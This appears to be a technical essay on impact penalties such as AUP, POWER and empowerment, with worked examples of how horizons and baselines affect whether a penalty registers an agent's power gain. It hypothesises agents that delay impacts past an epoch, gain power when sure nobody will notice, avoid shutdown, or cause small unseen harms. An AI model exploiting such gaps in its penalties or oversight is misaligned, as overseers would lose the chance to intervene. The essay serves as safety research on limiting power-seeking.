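Even a perfect rollout penalizes a delayed effect only once, when the agent sets it in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a door to leave a house for a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase and penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to go back and close the door.

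The same applies to power. If the robot's task requires it to start a process that would later give it a machine it doesn't need, it is penalized at the start and then has no reason to cancel the delivery. AUP's two-sided penalty gives it a reason not to cancel, because losing power is penalized as well as gaining it.

### Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline, which runs from the beginning of the episode. In the door example, the agent never leaves the house in this baseline and the vase stays intact, so the agent does better by closing the door.

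With this baseline, even a short horizon can deter the robot from ordering the machine. If H = 20 and D = 200, the penalty is still zero for the first 180 steps after the order. It then rises to 20 as the delivery approaches and stays at 20 for every step in which the robot has the machine, because a robot that had never acted would have no delivery within the next 20 steps. If the robot discounts future penalties at γ = 0.996, they add up to about 2,300 when it places the order. The machine is worth 112 for the robot's own task, so a λ of 0.05 is enough to deter it.

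The penalty covers only the next 20 steps, yet with the inaction baseline it deters a gain 200 steps away, because the robot anticipates the later penalties when it plans. The stepwise baseline produces no later penalties to anticipate. Deterrence under the inaction baseline therefore depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If it plans only a few steps ahead, it may place the order anyway, and an overseer who watches the penalty gets no warning until 180 steps later. The penalty then still gives the robot a reason to get rid of the machine, which the stepwise baseline would not.

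The disadvantage is that the agent also has a reason to undo its good results, as with the vase saved from the rubbish. A robot that earns its reward by installing a generator in a hospital would score higher if it dismantled it afterwards.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested this with an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase fell off the end and broke. With the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted absolute changes led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Penalties that counted only losses could avoid this if they did not discount for the time it takes to reach a state. Without a discount, moving the vase incurred no penalty because the move was reversible, so the agent had no reason to put it back. With the stepwise baseline, all the penalties worked well in this environment.

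Krakovna and colleagues argue that it is desirable to undo effects that are by-products of the task, like the open door, but not effects that are part of the task, like the rescued vase. They suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. If the agent receives a reward for every step in which the vase is intact, it has a reason to leave the vase alone after rescuing it. The hospital could likewise reward the robot for each step in which the generator works. The designer then has to describe the desired state of the world, but not list all the by-products.

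Their own method would not limit power without a change. It rewards an agent for preserving its ability to complete future tasks, but ability beyond what the agent would have had by doing nothing does not increase the reward. To penalize the delivery of a machine, a designer would have to combine the method's baseline with AUP's absolute differences.

The inaction baseline also becomes harder to compute over long periods. The designer has to know what the world would look like if the agent had never acted, and chance events make this ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The right comparison for the agent is with what this person would have done on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions, but they note that it is unclear how to make that comparison outside a simulation. Turner objected in 2018 that as time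 passes, an agent with this baseline ends up preserving the opportunities of an old course of events that now has little to do with the present.

A designer could restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that the agent has no reason to undo the result it has just achieved. But any process still running at that moment becomes part of the new baseline. If the robot orders the machine and finishes its task 100 steps later, the new baseline includes the pending delivery, and the remaining penalties disappear.

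### The larger of two penalties

In the 2018 version of AUP, Turner called the comparison of attainable utilities at the end of the agent's plan the long-term penalty. It counts effects that take time to develop. He proposed also computing an immediate penalty, which compares attainable utilities right after the action, and taking the larger of the two. This adds effects that fade before the plan ends, such as a temporary improvement to the agent's own abilities.

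The agent plans to the end of a fixed epoch, and each measurement of attainable utility extends m steps further. With r steps left, the long-term penalty therefore reaches about r + m steps ahead. If the epoch and m are both 1,000 steps and the robot places its order at the start, the penalty can count a machine that arrives up to 2,000 steps later. If the robot places the order with 10 steps left, the limit is about 1,010 steps.

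Turner listed as a flaw that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches. He asked how far agents would respond by postponing actions with long-term effects. In one of his small test worlds, an agent had postponed an action harmlessly. It had to cross a dog's path without running the dog over, and stopping in the path would have caused a penalty. Because the penalty assumed that the agent would stop after each action, the agent waited to cross until near the end of its plan, when little time was left in which to stand still. This shows that a fixed end point can affect when an agent acts.

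He also described mechanisms that would delay an impact until after the epoch ends, or even beyond the horizon for attainable utility. The agent would not order a machine for the sake of the next epoch, but it might still try to avoid the penalty by delaying an unwanted consequence of its plan. When the next epoch begins, the agent's record of past penalties returns to zero, and the baseline includes whatever was set in motion during the previous epoch. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* raises a related objection about agents that the first agent creates.

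An endless epoch would remove the boundary, but Turner expected it to make the agent do nothing. His version measured penalties in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. Over an unlimited wait, the paperclip's long-term effect would probably shrink to zero, and so would the unit. A safeguard then gives every action except the no-op a scaled penalty of 1.01, which is high enough to rule out all of them.

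The other obvious alternative is a window that moves with the agent, so that it always plans the same number of steps ahead. Turner thought this would make the agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would later disagree with its earlier plans. Suppose the window is 100 steps long, and the agent can use up a tool for a small reward at step 100 or save it for a large reward at step 101. At first the window includes only the small reward, so the agent plans to use the tool. One step later the window also includes the large reward, so the agent plans to save the tool instead. Turner could prove that an agent with a fixed epoch and a constant unit of impact assigns a plan the same expected value at every step. He accepted the boundary partly to keep this property.

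### Turner's replies

Turner's main reply was to make epochs very long, with 100 years as an example. Most of the agent's actions would then come long before the end of an epoch, and the penalty would count power from any process that delivers it within the epoch. This doesn't help with actions near the end of an epoch, and the agent would have to predict the consequences of its inaction for up to a century. Turner presented this version as an idealized design, and did not yet know how to make it practical to compute while keeping its other properties.

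He also proposed a check called "intent verification", in which the agent tests whether each action makes its own task more achievable within the epoch than doing nothing would. If it doesn't, the action receives the penalty of 1.01, which rules it out. The check should block a mechanism whose only purpose is to delay an impact, because it does nothing for the task. It should also block an order that delivers power only after the epoch ends, for the same reason.

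The check rests on a conjecture about what such plans have in common, and Turner left open whether it is sufficient. It also relies on actions being small, because an agent taking an action as broad as "go to the store and buy food" could include something unrelated and still pass. For broad actions, he suggested allowing only those at or near the best available for the task, and stopping when their impact becomes too large.

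Neither version covers an action that helps with the task and also starts a separate process. Suppose the robot builds a factory to complete its task, and the factory continues to expand on its own after the epoch. Building the factory makes the task more achievable, so the action passes the check. If the expansion matters only after more than r + m steps, the penalty doesn't count it either. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend the expansion.

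Turner's remaining reply is that people can commit in advance to switching the agent off when they observe bad behavior. Because AUP penalizes an agent heavily for altering its chance of shutdown, this commitment gives it a reason to avoid actions they would disapprove of. Turner called such reasons approval incentives. To discourage agents from waiting for the end of the epoch, people could also commit to switching off any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again.

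He questioned how far this reasoning could be trusted, conceding that an agent might still cause small harms if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. Delayed processes are a hard case because someone who sees the robot place an order can object before the machine arrives only if they understand what the order will lead to. Longer delays make that harder to foresee, so approval incentives are likely to be weakest for the same processes that the penalty doesn't count.

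## Why a very long horizon also fails to register some power

A designer worried about distant or delayed power has good reason to lengthen the penalty's horizon. But a long-horizon measure already counts power the agent could acquire later, so it barely changes when the agent acquires that power. This is why the one-step penalty never exceeded 1 when the robot ordered a machine. A general limit of this kind applies to POWER.

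### How much POWER one step can add

Suppose every reward lies between b and c, and the agent can move with certainty from state s to state s′ in one step and back in one step. As Proposition 5.5 of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

For the proof, let s be the state with more POWER. An agent in s′ can first move to s and then do whatever it would have done from there. The move itself brings a reward of at least b, so

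$$\text{POWER}(s',\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)$$

The gap between the two states is therefore at most (1−γ) times the difference between POWER(s, γ) and b. The result follows because POWER is an average reward and cannot exceed c.

The robot can walk back and forth between the hall and the workshop, so the proposition applies to these two rooms. Their POWER differs by 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.0012 at γ = 0.99, well within the limits of 0.1 and 0.01. The proposition doesn't apply to the storeroom, which the robot cannot leave. The hall has 0.25 more POWER than the storeroom at every γ.

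If k reversible steps connect two states, their POWER differs by at most k(c−b)(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and 50 steps, this limit is 5 at γ = 0.9, which is no restriction because POWER stays below 1. The limit falls to 0.2 at γ = 0.996 and to 0.005 at γ = 0.9999.

The proof uses only the move from the weaker state to the stronger one. Repeating the argument k times shows that an agent can gain at most (c−b)(1−γ^k) POWER in k deterministic steps, whether or not it can go back. A loss of POWER has no such limit unless the agent has a way to return.

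### The limit as γ approaches 1

Researchers call a world communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other. In his 2022 thesis, Turner proves that in such a world, POWER at γ = 1 is the same in every state. Since POWER changes continuously with γ, the differences between states are small when γ is slightly below 1.

At γ = 1, delays don't matter, and POWER depends only on how the agent could spend its time in the long run. An agent with a million dollars therefore has the same POWER as one that could earn a million dollars in a year, as long as nothing can stop the second agent from earning the money and the first could give its money away.

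The thesis also shows that at γ = 1, the agent cannot expect any action to raise its POWER, even in a world with irreversible changes, because it could already reach anything it can reach after the action. Its POWER can still rise by chance. In Turner's example, every action from a starting state leads with equal probability to a state with high POWER or one with low POWER. The starting state's POWER is the average of the two, so the agent may gain POWER, but its expected gain is zero.

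At γ = 1, a penalty that compares acting with doing nothing can still register a gain if the agent would lose something by doing nothing, such as when it disables its off-switch at the last moment or accepts an offer that is about to expire. If the opportunity stays open, the penalty is zero.

Raising λ does not solve this problem, because it also multiplies the penalties for irreversible changes, which have not shrunk. A designer could instead use POWER only to rank states. Turner proves that the ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so a ranking computed with γ just below 1 can still distinguish states whose POWER is almost equal. But a ranking doesn't show how much more power one state gives than another.

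In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the use of POWER to argue that AI agents will disempower humanity. He accepts the factor (1−γ)/γ in the definition of POWER, and none of his three main objections concerns the discount rate. But he notes that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for their conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources.

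The results for γ = 1 explain why an agent would avoid shutdown, which is irreversible. But at γ = 1, gathering resources does not raise an agent's POWER if it could just as well gather them later. The agent may still gather them because its own goal requires them.

One of Thorstad's objections applies at every horizon. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it over the other rooms, whatever the discount rate. POWER counts options regardless of how they affect people, and a different γ would not change that.

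### What SCALE does to the corridor

The total unscaled penalty for the 50-step corridor rose with γ, from 8.95 at γ = 0.9 to 45.2 at γ = 0.996. AUP divides each penalty by SCALE, the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing, which reverses the trend. The following figures illustrate this and were computed from the AUP formulas, not taken from a published result.

If the room is the only auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty for a step is (1−γ)/γ at any distance. Far from the room the penalty is small, but so is SCALE, and the distance cancels. A realistic set of auxiliary goals includes some that the agent can already achieve. So suppose a second auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every time step wherever the agent is. Walking doesn't affect this goal, but it adds 1/(1−γ) to SCALE. The scaled penalty for the step from distance d is then

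$$\frac{\gamma^{d}}{\dfrac{\gamma^{d+1}}{1-\gamma}+\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}} = \frac{\gamma^{d}(1-\gamma)}{1+\gamma^{d+1}}$$

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the scaled penalty if the agent, still 50 steps away, permanently seals the corridor.

| γ | Effective horizon | First step | Whole corridor | Sealing the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.0005 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
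| 0.975 | 40 steps | 0.0055 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.996 | 250 steps | 0.0018 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |

The penalty for the first step toward the room is highest at γ ≈ 0.975, where the effective horizon of 40 steps is close to the 50-step distance to the room. The penalty is lower with a much shorter horizon because the room is too far away to count. It is also lower with a much longer horizon, because arriving a step sooner adds at most one reward, while SCALE includes thousands of rewards that the agent can collect anyway.

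The total penalty for walking the whole corridor is highest at γ ≈ 0.91 and falls from there. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.9999, it shrinks by a factor of about 260, while the penalty for sealing the corridor grows about a hundredfold because the loss, like that of entering the locked storeroom, is permanent. The agent is penalized far more for the walk than for sealing the corridor at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.9999 the penalty for sealing is 200 times larger than the penalty for the walk.

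These differences affect how large λ has to be. Suppose the agent's own task also gives a reward of 1 per step in the room, and the agent plans with the same γ as the penalty. To keep the agent from walking down the corridor, the designer needs λ above 2.3 at γ = 0.9, about 2,400 at γ = 0.996 and about 4 million at γ = 0.9999.

Part of this increase for the corridor comes from the task reward, which also adds up over a longer future. The rest arises because the agent could still walk to the room later. The expiring offer for a machine separates the two effects. With the same two auxiliary goals, a λ of 250 is enough to deter the robot from accepting the offer at γ = 0.996, and a λ of 10,000 is enough at γ = 0.9999.

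### Attainable utility distance

Leaving out SCALE makes the numbers larger but does not close the gap between reversible and irreversible changes. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a version of AUP that divides the penalty only by the number of auxiliary goals. Turner's thesis analyzes this version with a quantity called attainable utility distance:

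$$d(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_R\left|V_R^*(s,\gamma) - V_R^*(s',\gamma)\right|$$

The distance between two states is the average absolute difference in their attainable utility, over reward functions R drawn from a distribution. If the designer draws the auxiliary goals at random, the AUP penalty is an estimate of λγ times the distance between the state after the action and the state after doing nothing. Because gains and losses do not cancel, the distance is at least as large as the difference in average optimal value.

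For rewards between 0 and 1, Turner proves that the distance between two states is above 0 but below 1 if the agent can get from either to the other in one step. In general, the distance can approach 1/(1−γ). A reversible step therefore accounts for at most 10% of the possible range at γ = 0.9, 0.4% at γ = 0.996 and 0.01% at γ = 0.9999.

Two states can also be close when the agent cannot move between them. In one of Turner's examples, the agent's future is the same from both states after the first step, so the distance is at most 1, however long that future is. The distance depends on how much the two futures differ, and reversibility is one reason they may differ very little.

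Multiplying the distance by 1−γ keeps it between 0 and 1 and allows Turner to extend it to γ = 1. At γ = 1, the distance between the hall and the workshop is 0, and the distance between the hall and the storeroom is 0.25. Turner also shows that if doing nothing preserves all the long-run options that one action leaves, and a second action leaves only some of them, the second action is farther from doing nothing. The same order holds at every γ close enough to 1. A far-sighted AUP penalty can therefore compare permanent losses well, even though it hardly registers movement.

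### Power the agent could give up but need not

Turner presents the small penalty for reversible movement as an advantage, because he wants AUP to penalize side effects but not small changes that the agent can easily undo. In their 2020 paper, Turner and his colleagues likewise accept that an agent may waste time pacing the factory floor, as long as it does not destroy the designers' ability to achieve their real goal. This makes sense for damage. If the agent moves a box and can put it back, the designers can correct its reward function so that it does.

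Reversibility is less reassuring when the agent gains power. An agent that has acquired money or a password can give it up, but usually has no reason to. The AUP formula counts a change as reversible if the agent could undo it, even if people could not make it do so. If the agent refuses to return the password and people cannot revoke it, they have lost control, though the change still counts as easy to undo.

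The time it takes to acquire power also matters more to people than to a far-sighted agent. At γ = 0.9999, a delay of 50 steps reduces the room's value to the agent by 0.5%. For an overseer, those 50 steps may be the only opportunity to intervene. An agent that already has the password can use it immediately, but one that still has to obtain it may leave time for someone to notice.

A long horizon can still register the gain if the agent expects people to intervene. Suppose that at each step before the agent reaches the room, there is a 1% chance that someone closes the corridor for good. The agent's attainable utility for the room then falls by an extra 1% for each step of distance. In the formula for the scaled penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying γ by 0.99. At γ = 0.9999, the total penalty for the corridor rises from 0.0025 to 0.22.

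So the penalty is smallest when the agent is sure that nobody will stop it. If it correctly predicts that people will not notice what it is doing, it loses almost nothing by waiting or by going ahead. If it expects them to take back its access soon, the penalty will register a step that secures that access, because doing nothing would mean losing it. That penalty may come only after the agent has acquired most of what it needs.

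### Combining several horizons

A short horizon misses distant power and a long one misses power that the agent could acquire later, so an obvious remedy is to use several horizons. The designer could compute the scaled penalty at all four values of γ in the table and apply the largest at each step. In this illustration, the penalty would be 0.0055 for the first step down the corridor, 0.77 for the whole corridor, and 0.50 for sealing it. No single horizon in the table gives a larger penalty in any column.

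The combination also brings back the disadvantage of a short horizon, because the largest penalty is never smaller than the one at γ = 0.9. A step next to the room gets a penalty of 0.05, about a thousand times what it would get at γ = 0.9999 alone. The formula depends only on the distance and the rewards, so the penalty is the same whether the room contains a coffee machine or the controls of a power station. To make the penalties differ, the designer has to choose auxiliary goals that one of these would help achieve and the other would not.

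Adding more horizons barely increases the penalty on distant power. Even with the best γ for every step, the scaled penalty from distance d would be at most about 0.28/d. The penalties would then total about 1.1 over all 50 steps of the corridor, and only about 2 over a corridor of 1,000 steps. Trained agents would also need separate estimates for each horizon, and the estimates for γ near 1 are harder to learn.

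A designer who measures POWER at several horizons has to look for gains at each one separately, because losses at some horizons can cancel out a gain at another when they are averaged. In the earlier example, moving from state A, with a few options nearby, to state B, with many options further away, changes POWER by −0.29 at γ = 0.5, −0.03 at γ = 0.9 and +0.13 at γ = 0.99. The average is −0.06, so a penalty on the average change would miss the gain at γ = 0.99.

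Using several horizons does not help with the machine that the robot can order at any time. If delivery takes 200 steps, the largest of the four scaled penalties for placing the order is 0.0012. The designer still needs a no-op rollout that lasts until delivery to register this gain in power.

With this rollout, the scaled penalty is 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, 0.38 at γ = 0.996 and almost 1 at γ = 0.9. A short discount horizon works best here because the rollout already covers the 200 steps, so the discount only has to distinguish having the machine from having to wait for it. A designer can therefore choose separately when to measure the agent's power and how far to look ahead from that point. This makes no difference for the corridor, because an agent that takes one step and then stands still never reaches the room.

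## Maps of empowerment and POWER computed at different horizons

In a small enough world, a researcher can compute a power measure for every position and draw the results as a map. If only the agent moves, the map also shows the penalty for each step. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, this penalty is the difference between the values of the old cell and the new one, because an agent that does nothing stays in its cell. Where all cells have the same value, the agent can move between them without penalty.

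No agent in the following studies is under a power penalty, and some seek high values. The maps therefore show only how much power a penalty would count at each horizon. They can't show whether the penalty would change an agent's behavior, which also depends on λ, the task reward and the planning horizon. An AUP penalty would need a separate map for each auxiliary goal.

### A maze at five horizons

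*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) contains the best-known map, which shows the empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Its sensor reports its position. Because the maze is deterministic, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in n actions, so the published values can be converted into numbers of cells. Salge and colleagues add the case of 100 steps.

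| Actions n | Empowerment | Reachable cells | Largest difference between two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 | 1.32 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 | 2.12 bits |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 | 2.06 bits |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 | 1.91 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits everywhere | 100 | 0 bits |

With n = 1, only the walls next to the agent affect its empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can have the same 1-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. For example, an agent in the middle of a 3 × 3 room can reach 5 cells with one action, the same number as in the field. With five actions, it can reach 9 cells in the room and 61 in the field.

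Suppose the room stands in that field, and someone unlocks a door in the middle of one wall. The agent's 1-step empowerment doesn't change. Its 2-step empowerment rises by 0.15 bits, because it can reach one more cell. Its 5-step empowerment rises by 1.58 bits, because it can now reach 27 cells instead of 9.

With n = 100, every cell on the maze map has the maximum value of 6.64 bits. The shortest route between any two of the maze's 100 cells has at most 99 steps, and the agent can use up spare actions by doing nothing, so it can reach every cell from every other. As n grows, a cell reaches the maximum once n is at least its distance from the farthest cell, so central cells reach it first.

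The last column of the table matters most for a penalty on changes in empowerment. An agent that walks from the least to the most empowered cell incurs a total penalty of at least 2.06 bits with n = 5, and none with n = 100. If it permanently walled itself into one half of the maze, the 100-step penalty would be 1 bit. The flat map corresponds to Turner's limit on how much POWER a reversible step can add, except that differences in empowerment reach exactly zero at a finite n, while differences in POWER only approach zero as γ approaches 1.

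### A box beyond the horizon

Klyubin and colleagues also placed a box on an endless grid without walls. An agent that walks into the box pushes it one cell further. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its 5-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

When the sensor measures the positions of both the agent and the box, empowerment rises near the box because the agent can arrive in the same cell with the box in different places, even though it can't reach any more cells. The highest value is 7.79 bits, or 221 distinguishable outcomes. More than five cells from the box, the value is 5.93 bits, the same as without the box.

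If an agent sets out for the box from 20 cells away, a 5-step penalty would therefore be zero for at least the first 14 steps. With a longer horizon, the penalty would start earlier. But a longer horizon can't make up for something the sensor leaves out. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, the map stays flat at any horizon, because pushing the box doesn't affect where the agent can go.

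A sensor that records too much also produces a flat map. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken, so it can tell all its action sequences apart and has the same empowerment everywhere. With five actions, this is about 2.32 bits per step. They call this problem and the flat map at 100 steps the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing and all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

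*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) reports a similar result for a taxi that drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. The taxi's 3-step empowerment is higher where the passenger is waiting and in cells up to two steps away, because from there it can reach the passenger and still have one action left for the pick-up. Once the passenger is in the car, the same happens around the destination.

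A 3-step penalty would not detect the taxi's approach until the taxi was two steps away. It would then penalize the taxi for going where its job requires. The map does not distinguish power the agent needs for its task from power it doesn't need.

### When nearby options reveal the larger layout

A short horizon is less of a problem when an agent's nearby options reliably indicate its position in the world as a whole, as they often do in the maze. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's 10-step empowerment with its average distance to all other cells and found that cells with high empowerment tended to have low average distances.

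Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested this relationship in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008) using closeness centrality, a graph-theory measure that is high when the shortest paths from a state to all the others are short. Computing it requires a map of the whole world, whereas n-step empowerment requires only the states within n steps.

Anthony and colleagues started an agent on top of the pushable box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which gave a network of 419,121 states. They then computed empowerment at 3, 5 and 7 steps for the states with the box in its original place. Near the box, empowerment and centrality rose together. Further away, centrality still varied with the distance to the box, but empowerment was constant. They call this the horizon effect, and it began further from the box when empowerment was computed over more steps.

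Their second world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, a few of which had very many connections. They computed empowerment for horizons from 2 to 7 steps. The two measures were again correlated, but when the horizon was too long, the agent could reach almost the whole network from anywhere, so nearly all nodes had the same empowerment.

A horizon of 7 steps or fewer can be too long to show differences between states in a network of 400,000 nodes, while 10 steps still leave clear differences in a maze of 100 cells. The number of steps at which the differences disappear depends much more on how closely connected the states are than on how many there are. Anthony and colleagues note that social networks and the World Wide Web have the same kind of structure as their artificial network. For an agent that acts through such a network, even a short horizon may be too long.

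Nobody has established in general when local empowerment reflects the layout of the whole world. Salge and colleagues suggest that the world may need to be similar throughout, since an agent can learn little from its surroundings about a distant region with different rules. This seriously limits a penalty based on local empowerment, because the places a designer worries about most are unlike the rest, such as a room with the controls of a power station. An agent several corridors away has the same nearby options whether or not the room exists.

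The relationship can also fail when distances stay the same but the danger changes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator in the maze. The predator would not change the average distance from a cell to the others. But if all actions had the same effect once the agent was dead, cells where the predator could catch the agent within n steps would have less empowerment.

### POWER from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.99

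POWER maps change with γ in a similar way, but they never become completely flat while γ is below 1. Suppose the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighboring one, and each cell's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so an agent with k cells to choose from, including its own, has POWER close to k/(k+1), the average value of the highest of k draws. That gives about 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor and 4/5 for a junction where three passages meet.

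In a maze map computed at γ = 0.01, junctions have the most POWER and dead ends the least, and a junction's location in the maze makes almost no difference to its POWER. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest around a few cells near the center of the maze.

At two junctions in this maze, the agent can move in three directions or stay. It needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner from one junction, but can reach any cell in 7 steps or fewer from the other. The two have about the same POWER at γ = 0.01, but the more central one has more at γ = 0.99. As γ rises between these values, high POWER gradually moves from the many local junctions to the center of the maze. The same happens in an irregular world of 220 cells, where POWER depends mostly on local features at γ = 0.1 and on longer distances at γ = 0.99.

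A far-sighted agent can settle in the best cell, or one nearly as good, wherever it starts, so the remaining differences in POWER come from the reward it loses on the way. Each step of the journey yields less reward than the best cell would, and each shortfall has a weight of roughly 1−γ. An agent that starts near the center has a shorter journey on average, so it loses less. Far-sighted POWER is therefore higher in more central cells, as empowerment is at moderate horizons.

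The colors of these maps can mislead a designer because each map's scale runs from its own lowest value to its own highest. The colors show which cells have more POWER at that γ, but not how much more. A map at γ = 0.99 can have as much contrast as one at γ = 0.01, even though neighboring cells differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, while a corridor and a junction differ by 0.05 at γ close to 0. Klyubin and colleagues also scaled each of their empowerment maps separately.

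A penalty depends on the actual differences in POWER between states. With γ close to 0, an agent that walks along a corridor and past a junction incurs a penalty of 0.05 on the way in and another 0.05 on the way out. After 10 junctions its total penalty is 1, more than the difference in POWER between any two states, though the agent may be no more powerful than when it started. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for the same 20 steps would be at most 0.2. The center would stand out on the map, but the agent would incur only a small penalty for going there.

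A designer can't tell whether an agent has gained power by comparing a cell's POWER at two values of γ, because POWER can change with γ even when the agent has gained nothing. If the agent can always stay in place, a cell's POWER never falls as γ rises, because the agent can keep the best reward it has found or move on to something better. But POWER can fall when the agent has to keep moving. At the hub with four spokes, it drops from about 0.8 to 0.65 as γ goes from near 0 to near 1.

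### Five actions and 5^n sequences

Empowerment also takes more computation at longer horizons. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of 5 steps and almost 10 million sequences of 10 steps. In a deterministic world, researchers can count the states reachable within n steps instead of listing the sequences. This let Anthony and colleagues work with 30 actions from the box, where there are about 10²¹ sequences but only 419,121 states.

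The shortcut doesn't work when actions have uncertain results. Two sequences may then lead to overlapping sets of outcomes, and the computation has to determine how well the agent could tell the sequences apart by their outcomes. The standard algorithm for this starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those with more distinctive outcomes. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the amount of computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five possible actions, one more step multiplies the number of sequences by five and the computation per round by 25.

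When actions have uncertain results, changing the horizon can also reverse the ranking of two states. Jung and colleagues compute empowerment in a world with three states and two actions, and express it as an effective number of outcomes. In one state, each action has a distinct result, so the number is 2 at every horizon. In another, the outcomes of the two actions overlap, and the number is 1.71 at one step, 2.17 at two steps and 2.02 at five. This state ranks below the first at one step and above it at every longer horizon they computed. The third state is a trap, where the number is always 1.

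Their larger experiments used simulated physical systems, including a bicycle and a robot gymnast on a high bar. The agent always chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. This kept the bicycle upright from many starting positions and brought the gymnast into a balanced handstand, without any reward for doing so.

The horizon was only 3 actions for the bicycle and 5 for the gymnast, with each action held for 4 simulation steps. The gymnast's horizon therefore covered 20 simulation steps with 243 action sequences. Allowing a new action at every simulation step would have required about 3.5 billion. However, a measure that holds each action for 4 steps leaves out anything the agent can do only by switching faster.

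Jung and colleagues chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired behavior, and reported that they knew no better way to set it than trial and error. A designer could similarly tune a penalty by lengthening its horizon until it registers a known gain in power. This would not show whether the horizon is long enough to register gains the designer hasn't thought of.

### Keeping only the most useful sequences

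Salge and colleagues describe a method from 2011 called impoverished empowerment, which extends the horizon by discarding most action sequences. The agent first considers all sequences of n steps and keeps a limited number that contribute most to its empowerment. If several lead to the same state, it keeps only one. It then repeats the process from the states where the selected sequences end.

Suppose an agent with five actions searches in rounds of 5 steps and keeps 10 sequences after each round. It can look 50 steps ahead by examining about 284,000 sequences, while a full search would examine about 10³⁵. Jung and colleagues report that an earlier pruning method of this type extended the horizon more than tenfold in discrete worlds with a similar amount of computation.

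Without noise, two sequences that end in neighboring cells count as much as two that end far apart. A small amount of noise improves the selection because it makes the outcomes of neighboring cells overlap, so the method favors sequences that lead to different regions.

A penalty that uses this method could miss power within its nominal horizon because the method discards some action sequences. An entrance to a long corridor adds only one state in the first round, the same as any other cell, even if the corridor leads to a room with many options. If the agent drops the sequence that ends at the entrance, it will not find the room in later rounds unless another route leads there. In the work that Salge and colleagues review, nobody has tested the method as part of a penalty, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

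### Discounted empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, address the flat map rather than the cost of computing it. They add up empowerment over many horizons and give the longer ones less weight. With δ for their discount factor, to distinguish it from the γ on rewards, the formula is

$$\mathfrak{E}_\delta(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \delta^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

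where 𝔈_{k+1} is empowerment with k+1 actions. They use δ = 0.95 and H = 32, so horizons of up to 10 steps have about half the total weight.

Five maps show empowerment in a gridworld, four at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps and one using the discounted sum over horizons. At 32 steps, most cells have about the same empowerment, but the discounted sum still differs between cells. A horizon at which all cells have the same empowerment adds the same amount to each cell's sum, so the differences come only from shorter horizons, where empowerment still varies.

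To give agents a useful starting point for learning, Schneider and colleagues first trained them to seek cells with high empowerment, and then trained them to reach particular goals. They repeated the second stage for every possible goal cell, in 835 runs, using a simple learning algorithm called REINFORCE. These agents needed less data to learn than agents that started from scratch. The benefit was smaller when the empowerment horizon was very short or too long. The discounted version did well without a search for the best n, and the choice of δ made little difference.

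The results depended on the learning algorithm, and preparation with discounted empowerment did not clearly help agents trained with PPO, a more advanced method. In a version of the gridworld where the agent sometimes slipped sideways, Schneider and colleagues tested 5-step empowerment instead of discounted empowerment. The evidence for discounted empowerment therefore comes from a deterministic gridworld, with agents that were trying to gain power.

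As a penalty, the discounted sum would still treat reversible and irreversible changes very differently. In the example of the robot and three rooms, the hall and the workshop differ in empowerment only at n = 1, so the penalty for walking between them would be 0.58 bits at any δ. Entering the storeroom would incur a penalty of about 26 bits at δ = 0.95, because the loss counts at every horizon. Summing over horizons means the walk is penalized again, but it also counts the permanent loss 33 times.

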